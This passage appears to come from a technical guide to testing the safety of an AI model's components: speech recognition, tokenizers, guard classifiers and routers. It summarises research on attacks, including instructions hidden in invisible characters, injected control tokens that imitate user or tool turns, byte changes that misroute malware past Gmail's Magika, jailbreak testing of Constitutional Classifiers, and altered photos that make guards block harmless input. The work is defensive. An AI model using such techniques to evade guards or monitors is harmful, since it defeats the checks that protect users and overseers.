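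1. Collect real voice messages with the callers' permission, including messages with long pauses, background noise, dropouts and two people talking at once.
2. Have two people transcribe each message without seeing the machine's version, and a third settle disagreements. Existing transcripts may not be good enough, since the HALAS annotators often found errors in those that came with their recordings.
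3. Mark the safety-relevant items in each message before running the recogniser.
4. Run every message several times with the same software and settings as the live system, because invented text can change from run to run.
5. Calculate the word error rate under at least two clean-up rules. Score safety-relevant items on the unedited transcript, so that no rule can remove a repeated "no".
6. Count safety-relevant items that are missing, changed or invented, and record what the assistant did in each case.
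7. Add recordings without speech, such as hold music and accidental calls, and pair them with short real answers such as "yes" and "okay". A recogniser has to do well on both.
8. Send the same recordings to the text guard and the audio guard, including harmful requests and threats that depend on tone. Report each guard's miss rate and false refusal rate.

The report of results for each kind of caller and recording condition should include the number of messages tested. If 100 messages from callers with a particular accent produce no serious failure, the true rate for that group could still be about 3%. As with handwritten letters, supporting a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 200 would take about 600 messages from that group. If the developer can't collect that many, the safety case should make a weaker claim for those callers, or the assistant should ask Ruth before acting on their messages.

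## Tokenizers

A tokenizer converts Ruth's letters and transcripts into numbers for the main model. It splits the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The guard classifier usually has its own tokenizer, so the two models can receive the same text split into different tokens.

### How a tokenizer splits "penguin"

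Most language models use byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes. The developer takes a large collection of text and splits it into bytes, the units in which computers store characters. A program finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring units, merges them into a new unit, adds that unit to the vocabulary, and repeats this many thousands of times. To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order.

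Suppose a very small tokenizer has learned five merges:

| Merge | "penguin" afterwards |
|---|---|
| None yet | p · e · n · g · u · i · n |
| i + n | p · e · n · g · u · in |
| e + n | p · en · g · u · in |
| p + en | pen · g · u · in |
| g + u | pen · gu · in |
| gu + in | pen · guin |

The vocabulary also contains "gu" and "in", so "pen · gu · in" is another valid way to split the word. But the tokenizer always produces "pen · guin", so the model normally trains only on that split.

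Before merging, a fixed rule cuts the text into chunks, for example at spaces, and no token can cross a cut. *TokEval* (2026) gives several such rules. The choice of rule matters most for numbers. Zheng and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers. Its accuracy was 36.5% with the digits grouped in threes from the left, as its tokenizer groups them, and 70.2% with the digits grouped in threes from the right.

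Models still perform fairly well when English text is split into tokens in unusual ways. With randomly chosen splits, three models from 2024 kept between 73% and 93% of their normal performance. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) repeated the test in 27 languages and found average losses of 10% to 24%, depending on the model. Losses were larger in languages whose words the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces. The main analysis left out nine languages, including Bengali and Tamil, because one tokenizer already split them almost into single characters. Extra training on varied splits reduced the losses, even when the training text was only in English.

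A developer can cause unusual splits by changing the tokenizer of a finished model. A user can also cause them if the service accepts token numbers instead of text, and some researchers have weakened models' safety training this way. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) notes that providers can prevent this by accepting only well-formed text.

### Tokens that the model barely trained on

Developers often build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another. A string that is common in the vocabulary's source but rare in the training text gets its own token, but the model learns almost nothing about it.

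Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, reported tokens of this kind in GPT-2 and GPT-3. When asked to repeat one, a model might give a different word or insult the user. In the post's comments, readers traced several tokens to Reddit users who had posted tens of thousands of comments containing only a number. OpenAI had probably filtered those comments out of the training text. OpenAI appears to have patched ChatGPT by mid-February 2023. The cause was not specific to OpenAI, however. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a detection method and found under-trained tokens in every model they tested, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

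The problem persists. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi et al., 2026) cites reports of it in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. Tang, Qi and colleagues also asked ten openly available models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. On average, the models failed at least one task for 14.9% of tokens. A model can know a word well and still miscount its letters, so this figure doesn't show that the problem has grown since 2024.

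Ruth's assistant could run into such a token by accident, for example in a company name written as one word. In one of Tang's examples, a missing space made a model describe a game about building forts instead of the icon library it was asked about.

Deleting the merge that creates a bad token can break longer words that depend on the same merge. In the penguin example, deleting "g + u" would also prevent "guin" from forming. On Qwen3.8-27B, deleting such merges repaired 41% of the failing tokens but broke 6.5% of the good ones, so the total number of failures rose. Tang and colleagues instead left the tokenizer unchanged and replaced each bad token with a tested sequence of other tokens that spells the same text. Across the ten models, this repaired 85% of the failing tokens and broke none of the good ones.

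### Look-alike and invisible characters

Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, contains many characters that look alike. A Latin "a" and a Cyrillic "а" have different numbers, so replacing one with the other in a word changes the tokens a tokenizer produces, usually to a string of rare fragments.

*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports that a small classifier's detection rate for AI-written text fell from 100% to 59% when the text contained look-alike characters. A guard classifier of similar design could have the same weakness, although the study did not test one.

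Character normalisation converts different versions of a character into one. *Data interference* (2025) explains the two kinds of equivalence that Unicode defines. Canonically equivalent characters should always look and behave the same, such as "é" stored as one character or as "e" plus an accent. Compatibility equivalent characters share a meaning but may look different, such as ordinary and extra-wide letters. Latin and Cyrillic letters that look alike are not equivalent in either sense, so standard normalisation does not convert one into the other. A developer who wants to convert them needs a separate table.

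*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which also concerns detecting AI-written text, combines such a table with standard normalisation and the removal of invisible characters. This takes hardly any computing time. Cleaning the text just before classification helped, but cleaning the training text as well made the classifier worse, because it was no longer trained on examples of altered text.

Invisible characters can also carry text that Ruth cannot see. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested five models from two companies on instructions hidden this way. Without tools, the models complied in at most 17% of cases. With tools, the rates ranged from 0.9% for GPT-4o-mini to 47.4% for a Claude Sonnet model. Some of the tests gave the models hints about the hidden text, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary use. But they suggest that an assistant that can run code needs more protection than one that only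 answers questions.

### Control tokens in outside text

Chat models use reserved control tokens to mark where the system's instructions end, where a user's turn begins and what a tool has returned. For open models, the text for each control token is public. If that text appears in an input document, such as a tenant's letter, the tokenizer may convert it into the real control token. The main model then receives the same input as if the assistant's own software had started a new turn.

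*Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) checked the tokenizers of 256 widely downloaded chat models and found that all of them could make this conversion. The usual remedy is a setting that treats control tokens in messages as ordinary text. With it on, 56.6% of the tokenizers were still exposed, because the setting covers only tokens that the developer has labelled as special, and many markers for tool results and reasoning lack that label. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) independently found the same gap for tool markers in 33 of 67 tokenizer configurations, which together serve 255 of the 400 most-downloaded chat models.

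Yang's team wrote a version of the tokenizer that cannot produce control tokens from outside text at all. It passes the characters on unchanged, as ordinary tokens. The benefit depended on what the injected text imitated:

| Test | Attack success with the standard tokenizer | With the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in plain words, no imitation | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Imitated user turn | 99.9% | 92.8% |
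| Imitated tool result | 33.1% | 7.4% |
| Imitated system instruction | 46.9% | 68.0% |

The improvement for tool results came almost entirely from one model, and imitated system instructions became more effective. The change helped more when the system's own instructions told the model to treat the user's message as data. There, the success rate of an imitated user turn fell from 98.3% to 50.0% on one model and from 99.0% to 23.3% on another. Zhan's team compared the same two encodings of the markers in tool results. Encoding them as ordinary tokens lowered attack success by 39 to 66 percentage points in three model families, but by only 8 on Qwen3-8B, which still recognised the imitation from its wording.

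Ruth's developer should therefore close this route but cannot base the hijacking claim on having closed it. If a provider hosts the main model, the developer also has to ask how the provider's tokenizer handles control tokens, including those for tool results.

### When the guard and the main model split text differently

Some tokenizers change text before splitting it, a step called normalisation. *TokTier* (2026) lists the normalisation built into several tokenizers. Qwen3's combines letters and accents into single characters, while those of Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss change nothing. One common version of BERT, an older small model on which developers still build classifiers, lower-cases the text and alters accents. If a developer sent the same input to a Llama main model and a guard based on that version of BERT, the two models would receive different text.

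Tokenizers can also split the same text into different numbers of tokens. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) found that text that was 20 tokens long for DeBERTa was about 35 tokens long for Llama Guard, a guard classifier. The test used random sequences of tokens, so the ratio for ordinary letters is probably different. The difference matters if the guard has a length limit. Suppose a letter is 400 tokens long for the main model and 600 for a guard that accepts at most 512. Unless the developer sends the letter in parts, the guard never receives the end of it.

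The guard and the main model may both interpret the letter correctly even if they split it differently. The danger is a harmful request that only the main model interprets correctly. Zhan and colleagues mention earlier work that exploited the way guard models split text.

### Codes for pictures and sound

Some multimodal models also turn pictures and sound into tokens from a fixed list, called a codebook. For each part of a picture, the encoder produces a list of numbers, which the tokenizer replaces with the nearest codebook entry. If the numbers lie almost halfway between two entries, a tiny change in the picture can change which entry the tokenizer picks. Other models pass on the encoder's numbers directly, so Ruth's developer should ask the provider which design the main model uses.

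*On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues, 2026) measured how much deliberate changes of this kind can harm later components. With the UniTok tokenizer, average accuracy at naming what was in a picture fell from 84.1% to zero. The researchers then retrained the tokenizer to give altered and unaltered pictures similar codes. One retrained version scored 65.1% on altered pictures, but only 77.8% on unaltered ones.

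Counting how many codes change is not a good way to measure robustness, as Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026) showed in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*. They tested four tokenizers on chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and pictures of skin. One classifier used the codes, and another used a picture rebuilt from them. The table shows the results for MedITok, a tokenizer made for medical images. A score of 1 means the classifier ranks every image with disease above every image without it, and 0.5 is chance.

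| Alteration | Codes changed | Score from the codes | Score from the rebuilt picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.919 | 0.954 |
| Aimed at the diagnosis | 81.3% | 0.744 | 0.000 |
| Aimed at the tokenizer alone | 98.6% | 0.239 | 0.923 |
| Control with smaller shifts in the encoder's numbers | 99.3% | 0.868 | 0.951 |

The control changed nearly every code but did little damage. The harm depended on how far the encoder's numbers moved and on what the system did with the codes. A tokenizer that passes a test in one product may therefore fail in another. MedITok was the most accurate of the four on unaltered images when the classifier used the codes, but it lost the most accuracy when the attack targeted the tokenizer. None of the six defences fixed every failure.

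Speech tokenizers use similar codes, and ordinary noise can change many of them while the words remain clear to a listener. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *StableToken*, added several kinds of noise to recordings and counted the codes that changed, disappeared or appeared. The total was 26.2% for the best existing tokenizer trained on transcripts and 10.2% for their own, which computes each code in five parallel ways and takes a majority vote. *Factorized Self-Supervised Speech Tokenization* (2026) reports another design that changes about half as many codes as the tokenizers it was compared with. Given the medical results, a lower count does not by itself show that fewer errors reach the user. However, when Song's team connected their tokenizer to a language model, the model recognised noisy speech better, and its lead grew as the noise increased. These tests did not include deliberate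 attacks.

### Are tokenizers a core design decision?

Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*, argue that developers too often inherit a tokenizer without checking that it suits their languages and uses. The position paper, published in January, asks developers to:

- look for under-trained tokens and for debris such as fragments of web code
- compare how many tokens the same amount of text needs in different languages
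- include the tokenizer in adversarial testing, with careful treatment of control tokens
- document the tokenizer's design and known limits, and keep track of its versions

Many of these checks work on finished models without retraining. *TokSuite* (2025) trained small models with different tokenizers and concluded that the tokenizer affected how well a model handles variations in text more than the amount of training did.

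Alqahtani and colleagues offer little evidence for their security claims. In a single paragraph that cites two studies, they attribute adversarial token sequences, prompt injection and look-alike attacks to weaknesses in tokenization and preprocessing. They ran no experiments and call their claims hypotheses. Audits by Yang's and Zhan's teams have since provided much better support for the concern about control tokens. But the claim about prompt injection is too broad. In Yang's tests, an instruction in plain words succeeded about 62% of the time with either tokenizer, so that part of the problem has to be solved outside the tokenizer.

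### Five checks and what they cost

| Check | Main cost | Risk for less common languages and scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the vocabulary | Three tasks for each of Qwen3.8's 248,320 tokens means about 745,000 short requests | Deleting rare tokens can cut words into more pieces |
| Use one character normalisation for all components | Little computation, but someone has to maintain the rules | The rules can remove marks and letters that carry meaning |
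| Keep control tokens out of outside input | Changes to the tokenizer software, or damage to some text if a filter deletes the markers | Small, if the filter leaves all other characters alone |
| Test agreement between guard and main model | Test texts and reviewers for every language | Languages without reviewers may go untested |
| Control versions | Slower updates and repeated tests | Tests in English alone can miss harm to other languages |

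For the vocabulary audit, *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) proposes using a model's weights to search for suspicious tokens without running the model. Ruth's developer has no access to the weights but can ask the assistant to repeat the names of all her tenants, streets and suppliers.

Normalisation carries the greatest risk for users who don't write in English. The method in *DeBERTa-ConPara* removes accents, which would turn the Spanish "pagó" ("he paid") into "pago" ("I pay"). It also converts Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes to Latin letters, which would garble a letter written in Russian. *Reverse CAPTCHA* warns that removing all invisible characters breaks some Indian scripts and emoji. A gentler rule would apply only canonical normalisation to every text and flag words that mix alphabets. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the original with the normalised text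 and logging every character removed. The developer can then show Ruth the original if the difference might matter.

Encoding control-token markers as ordinary text is better than deleting them. Yang and colleagues asked models to copy, count or edit passages containing such markers. The models succeeded 8.5% of the time with the standard tokenizer, 2.2% when a filter deleted the markers, and 59.9% with a new tokenizer that encoded them as ordinary text. Deletion would do Ruth little harm because tenants hardly ever write about control tokens, but it could ruin a programming assistant's answers.

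In an agreement test, the developer sends the same harmless and harmful texts to the guard and the main model, with ordinary variations in capitals, accents and spacing, and counts how often the guard's verdict changes while the main model still interprets the request correctly. The test should also include long texts with the harmful part at the end, and the developer should report results separately for each language. This test does not measure the guard's overall accuracy.

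Version control has to cover the tokenizer's files as well as the model's. *KinyaMed* (2026), a study of a medical text classifier for a language with little training data, reports that when the tokenizer file was missing, the software loaded a vocabulary of five tokens and raised no error. The model kept returning well-formed answers to text it could not read, which in a clinic would look like a working service. To catch this, the developer can store the correct token numbers for a few sentences in each supported language and check that the tokenizer still produces them whenever the system starts. If a provider hosts the model and doesn't reveal token numbers, the developer can compare token counts and answers instead.

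## Small classifiers that screen and route inputs

The file router and the input guard classifier in Ruth's assistant don't change a tenant's file, so a saved copy looks normal even after a wrong decision. A tester therefore has to record the router's choice and the classifier's verdict as well as the file's content.

### Why developers use small classifiers

A small classifier can screen messages with much less computation than the main model, which would have to run twice for each message if it also did the screening. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) presents a guard classifier for text and images that has about 3 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory. It answers with one token, "yes" or "no".

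Some small guards are slow because they write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In *Guarding with Judgment*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) timed three guards that write text first and found median times of 4.5 to 5.8 seconds per input, with the smallest guard taking the longest. Ruth would hardly notice this delay with a scanned letter, but a caller on the phone would.

Developers can also change a separate guard without retraining the main model. Mistral points out that the same content may be fine in a tool for security researchers but harmful on a mental-health platform. Shieldstral receives the policy as a plain question along with the content, so a developer can change the policy by rewriting the question. After each such change, earlier test results may no longer apply.

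A wrong decision has different consequences in guard classifiers, routers and cascades. A false alarm from a guard classifier blocks a harmless message, while a router's error sends the message to the wrong component. A false alarm at the first stage of a cascade only uses some extra computation, because a stronger model checks the message next. Developers can therefore make the first stage very sensitive.

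OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes both a router and a cascade. The router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, depending on the type of conversation, its difficulty, the tools needed and the user's wishes. This choice affected safety, although the router made no safety judgement. When OpenAI added known attack techniques to requests for help with non-violent crime, the fast model gave unsafe answers 6.6% of the time and the reasoning model 0.5%. Newer models have since replaced these two. OpenAI also kept training the router on user behaviour, such as when people switched models. Any router that keeps learning can make a test out of date without a new release.

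The cascade was meant to prevent help with biological weapons. A topic classifier checked whether content concerned biology, and a reasoning model then examined whatever did. In testing, the topic classifier caught 96.0% of biology conversations, and the 4% it missed would not have reached the reasoning model. About a quarter of the conversations it escalated had nothing to do with biology, but escalating them blocked nobody.

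### How a small router misdirected Gmail attachments

Gmail checks attachments for malware, which is software that harms a computer or steals data. The most thorough scanners are too slow to run on every file, and each specialises in certain file types. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, describe three steps:

1. A fast scan looks for known malware.
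2. One or more file-type detectors choose a specialised scanner.
3. That scanner examines the file more closely.

One of the detectors was Magika, a small neural network that Google developed and published. It read only 1,536 bytes of each file, from the beginning, middle and end. Google reported that on ordinary files it identified file types 12% better than the earlier rules, by F1 score, and sent 11% more files to specialised document scanners.

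Nasr's team, most of whom worked at Google or Google DeepMind, tested attacks on Magika using seven common file types. By changing 13 bytes, they made it misidentify files 90% of the time while keeping the files in working order. A misidentified PDF may go to a scanner for Windows programs. Even an excellent PDF scanner would then fail to stop the file, because it would never receive it.

The 90% figure is for Magika alone. To test the whole system, the researchers sent one malicious PDF to a second account of their own, with the Gmail team's permission, and Gmail delivered it. They also had to get around separate rules about file names, and some devices might not have opened the file in the form it arrived in. Because they sent only one file, the test shows that the attack was possible but doesn't measure how often it would have worked.

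The design error was to give a security job to a component that was not built to withstand attack. Magika's developers had openly stated this limitation and invited researchers to look for weaknesses. Gmail added Magika because it was more accurate for many file types, and came to rely on it to choose the scanner for those types. Magika's accuracy figures depended on what safety manuals call an assumption of use, in this case that nobody deliberately alters the file to mislead the detector, which no email service can guarantee.

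Gmail also used the same weights that Google had published. An attacker could therefore test changes on their own computer until one worked, without sending Gmail anything. Nasr and colleagues looked for a private version of Magika on which attacks developed against the public one would rarely work. They don't conclude that Google should have kept Magika private, since publication also allowed researchers to study the problem and develop a defence.

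| Change to the private version | Effect | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain it from a different random starting point | Attack success with 10 changed bytes fell from 90% to 35% | Success rose again when the attacker trained more imitation models |
| Train it on altered files | It resisted small changes | Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97%, and below 90% in the strongest version |
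| Scramble its input with a secret key | A well-resourced attacker needed 50 changed bytes for 20% success | An attacker with the key and the private weights could still succeed |

Google deployed the third defence in Gmail. The private model learns to identify files from their scrambled bytes, and an attacker without the key cannot reproduce the model's input. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. It has to be light because heavier scrambling made the model much less accurate.

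Attacks may still be practical after the increase from 13 bytes to 50, because malware authors can often change hundreds of bytes without affecting what a file does. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the number of bytes is an imperfect measure of effort. They wanted the router to no longer be "the weakest link", but their experiments compare versions of the router with one another, not with the scanners behind it. The results show that the router became much harder to mislead, but not which part of the system is now the weakest.

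Ruth's file router carries the same risk on a smaller scale. If the developer built it on a public model, anyone can practise attacks on that model.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Magika decided which single scanner a file went to. In a cascade, the small model decides only whether an item needs a closer look, and researchers at Anthropic have tested this arrangement extensively. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January, describe four successive systems that guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

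- The last-generation system used one guard for the request and another for the answer.
- The exchange classifier judged each answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless until someone reads the question.
- The two-stage cascade put a smaller model in front, which checked everything and escalated about 10% of traffic.
- The production system replaced that smaller model with a probe, which escalated about 5.5%.

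Testers tried to find one strategy that would get the main model to answer eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
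|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The biggest change is in compute, which the cascade cut by a factor of 5.4 relative to the exchange classifier. A newer and more efficient second-stage model accounts for a factor of 3, so the two-stage design contributed a factor of about 1.8. The first stage was about a third the size of the second. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the first uses about 0.33 units on every exchange, while the second adds an average of 0.10 because it runs on a tenth of them. The first stage therefore accounts for 0.33 ÷ 0.43, or 77%, of the remaining compute.

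The probe nearly eliminated that extra computation. A probe is a simple formula that turns activations, the internal numbers a model computes while generating text, into a score for harmfulness. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one publicly available model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters.

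A probe has to score an answer while the model is still writing it, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. Two exchanges can begin with the same harmless sentences even if only one later turns harmful. The training method therefore gives the most weight to the points where the probe's score is highest. It also averages the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word does not get a harmless exchange flagged. If the score passes a threshold, the production system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

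A probe also avoids one kind of version mismatch, since it works from the input that the main model received. But it may share the main model's mistakes. If the main model misreads a word in a photo, its activations will probably reflect the misreading. Ruth's developer could not add a probe without the model provider's help, because a probe needs access to the model's internals. Probes can also work less well for some users. The one in this study flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

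The production system's test lasted an estimated 1,736 hours. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, but no attack that drew answers to all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model's. Testers in the rewards programme had also found no attack on the earlier two-stage cascade that drew answers to all eight in similar detail to an unguarded model's. But Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the programme found universal attacks on that cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. A safety case that cites such a test should therefore state who the attackers were and what tools they had.

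The small counts also limit what we can conclude from the table. If the production system were as vulnerable as the cascade, testers would still find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts nearly half the time. The test questions, the rewards and the main model behind the guard also changed between systems. The evidence for lower cost is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the production system resists attacks better than the cascade.

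The production system's refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic, during which the system ran in the background. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that the system flagged. Some flagged queries were presumably harmful, so the false refusal rate was probably a little lower. If Ruth receives 20 messages a day, a rate of 0.05% would mean one refusal every 100 days on average.

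### Which inputs a guard covers

A guard that works well on written questions about weapons may not screen photos. Cunningham and colleagues do not break down their comparison of the four systems by type of input. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card says that its biology cascade scanned user messages, external tool calls and the model's final output. These are stages of a conversation, and a user message can include a picture, so anyone relying on such a guard still needs to find out whether it examines the picture itself, text recognized in the picture, or only the typed words.

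OpenAI ran the cascade on all traffic to its reasoning model and that model's mini version. OpenAI does not mention the fast model in this part of the card, so whether the cascade ran may also have depended on where the router sent a request. A coverage table for a safety case should therefore list every route as well as every type of input.

Developers who choose an open guard can usually find out which types of input it accepts. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) compares Mistral's guard of the same name, which accepts text and images, with ten others. Six of those accept only text, one accepts only images, two accept both, and OmniGuard accepts text, images and audio.

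### How well guards judge pictures

Shieldstral reduces every judgement to one yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?", and compares the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no". The safety score is e^yes ÷ (e^yes + e^no), and Shieldstral flags anything above 0.5. For example, raw scores of 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no" give a safety score of 0.88. Mistral recommends a separate query for each policy, so checking ten policies means running the model ten times. A single broad question needs only one run but does not show which policy the content violated.

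The table shows F1 scores on three collections of images, some with accompanying text.

| Guard | VLGuard | UnsafeBench | LlavaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral, 3B | 97.7 | 81.8 | 72.0 |
| OmniGuard, 7B | 88.5 | 72.6 | 71.7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, 4B | 84.2 | 67.7 | 70.0 |
| LlavaGuard, 7B | 69.5 | 63.9 | 81.4 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 59.9 | 30.8 | 21.9 |

Size is a poor guide to performance here, since the smallest guard has the highest average and the largest has the lowest. Shieldstral averages 83.8, but its best and worst results differ by almost 26 points. LlavaGuard does best on the collection its own developers built, which suggests that a high score depends partly on the guard and the test using the same definition of harmful content.

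In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained another family of guards on 1.5 million examples. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.7 on seven tests with images, compared with 75.6 for the best guard from another team and 45.1 for Llama Guard 4. Its average can't be compared with Shieldstral's because the two teams used different sets of tests.

In the three tests that He and colleagues report, the SafeAtlas guard beat the other guard by 3 points on one test of answers, 8 on another and 13 on a test of requests. But Wang's team had used validation data from the two collections the tests came from to decide how to label their training examples. Their guard was therefore better matched to these tests, and the ranking could change on Ruth's photos.

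The training labels for requests and answers combined the verdicts of three existing guards. When all three agreed, the example counted as clearly safe or clearly unsafe, and disagreements produced three levels in between. In a manual check of 4,500 examples, 94.3% of the labels were correct. This method uses disagreement well, but if all three guards miss the same kind of harm, the new guard learns to label it safe.

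The same guard can score differently when different teams test it, even if the guard hasn't changed. On the LlavaGuard collection, Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety scored 70.0 in Mistral's tests and 43.0 in tests by Wang's team. Mistral notes that some of the images were unavailable, and the teams may also have used different instructions or settings. As with transcribers, a supplier's score may not apply to the live system.

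### What a guard does to the answers

A guard's F1 score measures its verdicts, not the answers users get from the whole system. He and colleagues measured those answers by placing different guards before or after a small main model, Qwen3-VL-4B. Their risk score averages results on five collections of mostly harmful requests, and their help score averages results on four collections that also penalise unnecessary refusals. Higher is better for both.

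| Guard | Guard before the main model: risk / help | Guard after the main model: risk / help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 / 67.2 | 76.5 / 67.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 80.8 / 68.7 | 80.1 / 68.1 |
| Shieldstral | 85.5 / 65.6 | 80.8 / 67.8 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni | 92.7 / 47.8 | 90.1 / 61.5 |
| JudiAct | 86.2 / 69.8 | 86.0 / 68.8 |

GuardReasoner-Omni, which blocked over a third of ordinary questions in the audio tests, again had a high detection rate but reduced helpfulness. Running it after the main model instead of before recovered about 14 points of helpfulness and worsened the risk score by less than 3 points. In that position, it classifies an actual answer instead of predicting how the main model will respond to a suspicious request. However, the main model has to write every answer, including those that the guard blocks.

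JudiAct, the researchers' own guard, can allow or refuse a request, add a warning, or ask for more information. For example, if a user asks for the way to the lift and the picture shows a fire, a warning with directions to a safe exit would be more useful than a refusal, which would leave the user without help.

JudiAct improved both scores but did not make the main model safe. In one collection of harmful requests with images, 25.3% still succeeded, down from 40.8%. Small differences in how much the guards help should not decide which one to use, because the study used one small main model and another AI model graded most of the answers.

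Guards have particular difficulty judging a picture and a request together. A photo of a frayed lifting strap is harmless in a lesson where no load is attached, but a question about lifting with the same strap calls for a warning. He et al. tested 120 groups of four pairs, each group combining two pictures with two requests. Their model, JudiAct, judged the combined risk correctly for all four pairs in 39 groups, compared with one for the general-purpose model they built it from.

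### Making a guard block harmless pictures

Attackers may also want a guard to block harmless inputs. Shi, Yin and colleagues (*The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, 2026) slightly altered harmless everyday photos so that guards would reject them. The attackers had full access to each guard's weights but did not know what question a user would ask about the photo. Four openly available guards blocked 76% to 86% of the altered photos, although they had accepted nearly all the originals.

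Photos altered to mislead one guard caused false alarms on the other three in at most 3.7% of cases, probably because the guards process images differently. Each photo targeted a single guard, so the result doesn't show what an attacker could achieve by targeting several at once. In the Magika study, attacks carried over much more easily between retrained versions of the same model. Retraining a public model may therefore not be enough to give a developer a guard that attackers cannot practise on.

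Simple image processing reduced the attack's success only a little. In a test with smaller changes to the photos, compression lowered the success rate from 78% to 71%, blurring to 67% and smoothing to 61%. The four guards tested did not include Shieldstral or the SafeAtlas models, whose resistance to this attack needs a separate test.

Ruth's current guard receives only recognized text, so this attack would not affect it. If the developer adds an image guard, someone could use the attack to stop a tenant's photo of a leak from reaching her. The flat below might then flood, even though neither safety claim would have failed. Shi and colleagues also warn that users frustrated by repeated false alarms may turn a guard off, which would weaken support for the misuse claim. As with blocked voice messages, the assistant could show Ruth a blocked photo with a warning and not act on it.

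### Are helper models less robust than the main model?

The Magika case and the false alarms show that small models can fail badly when an attacker has their weights. Some also fail without any attack. For example, the older guard Llama Guard 3 Vision caught none of the harmful pictures in two of the image collections that Wang's team tested it on. But none of these studies attacked a main model under the same conditions, so they don't show that the helper models were weaker than the main model.

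In some tests, the guard stopped many more attacks than the model's own safety training did. Anthropic reports that 86% of attacks succeeded against an unguarded model and 4.4% succeeded once the first generation of Constitutional Classifiers was in place, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that had defeated the model's safety training. Specialised training can also matter more than model size. On three collections of harmful requests and answers, Shieldstral had an average F1 score of 76.1, while the slightly larger general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-4B scored 41.4 as a guard.

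The choice of test set can make either the main model or the monitor look weaker. In OpenAI's tests, the GPT-5 reasoning model responded safely to 92.1% of difficult prompts from biosafety experts, and the second stage of the cascade caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in its own test. These rates aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI built the second test partly from attacks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, and testing a component on its past failures makes it look worse than a test written for another purpose would.

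The attacker's goal also matters. Someone who seeks dangerous instructions has to get past the guard and still receive a useful answer from the main model, and these aims can conflict. Cunningham and colleagues found that two attacks designed to evade guards reduced the main model's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, respectively. The guard therefore made the attacks less useful even where it failed to block them. An attacker who wants a harmless photo blocked or a file misrouted only has to fool the guard or the router, and a stronger main model doesn't prevent that.

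A guard can also be an easier target than the main model because many guards have public weights, while many main models are available only as a service. An attacker with the weights can test changes in private, but one who has to send every attempt to a live service leaves a record and may lose the account. This difference can matter even if the guard and the main model would be equally robust under equal conditions. Mistral publishes the weights of its guard Shieldstral, and the download page, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, lists encoded text and very long documents among the inputs that can make the guard less reliable. Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026) describes the release as a public preview, so later versions may behave differently.

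Testers of Ruth's assistant should attack the guard and the main model separately under equal conditions, and also attack the two together. They should record which component stopped each attack and whether any answer that got through would have been useful to the attacker. If the guard's weights are public, the testers should have them too.

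## Combining component results into a figure for the whole system

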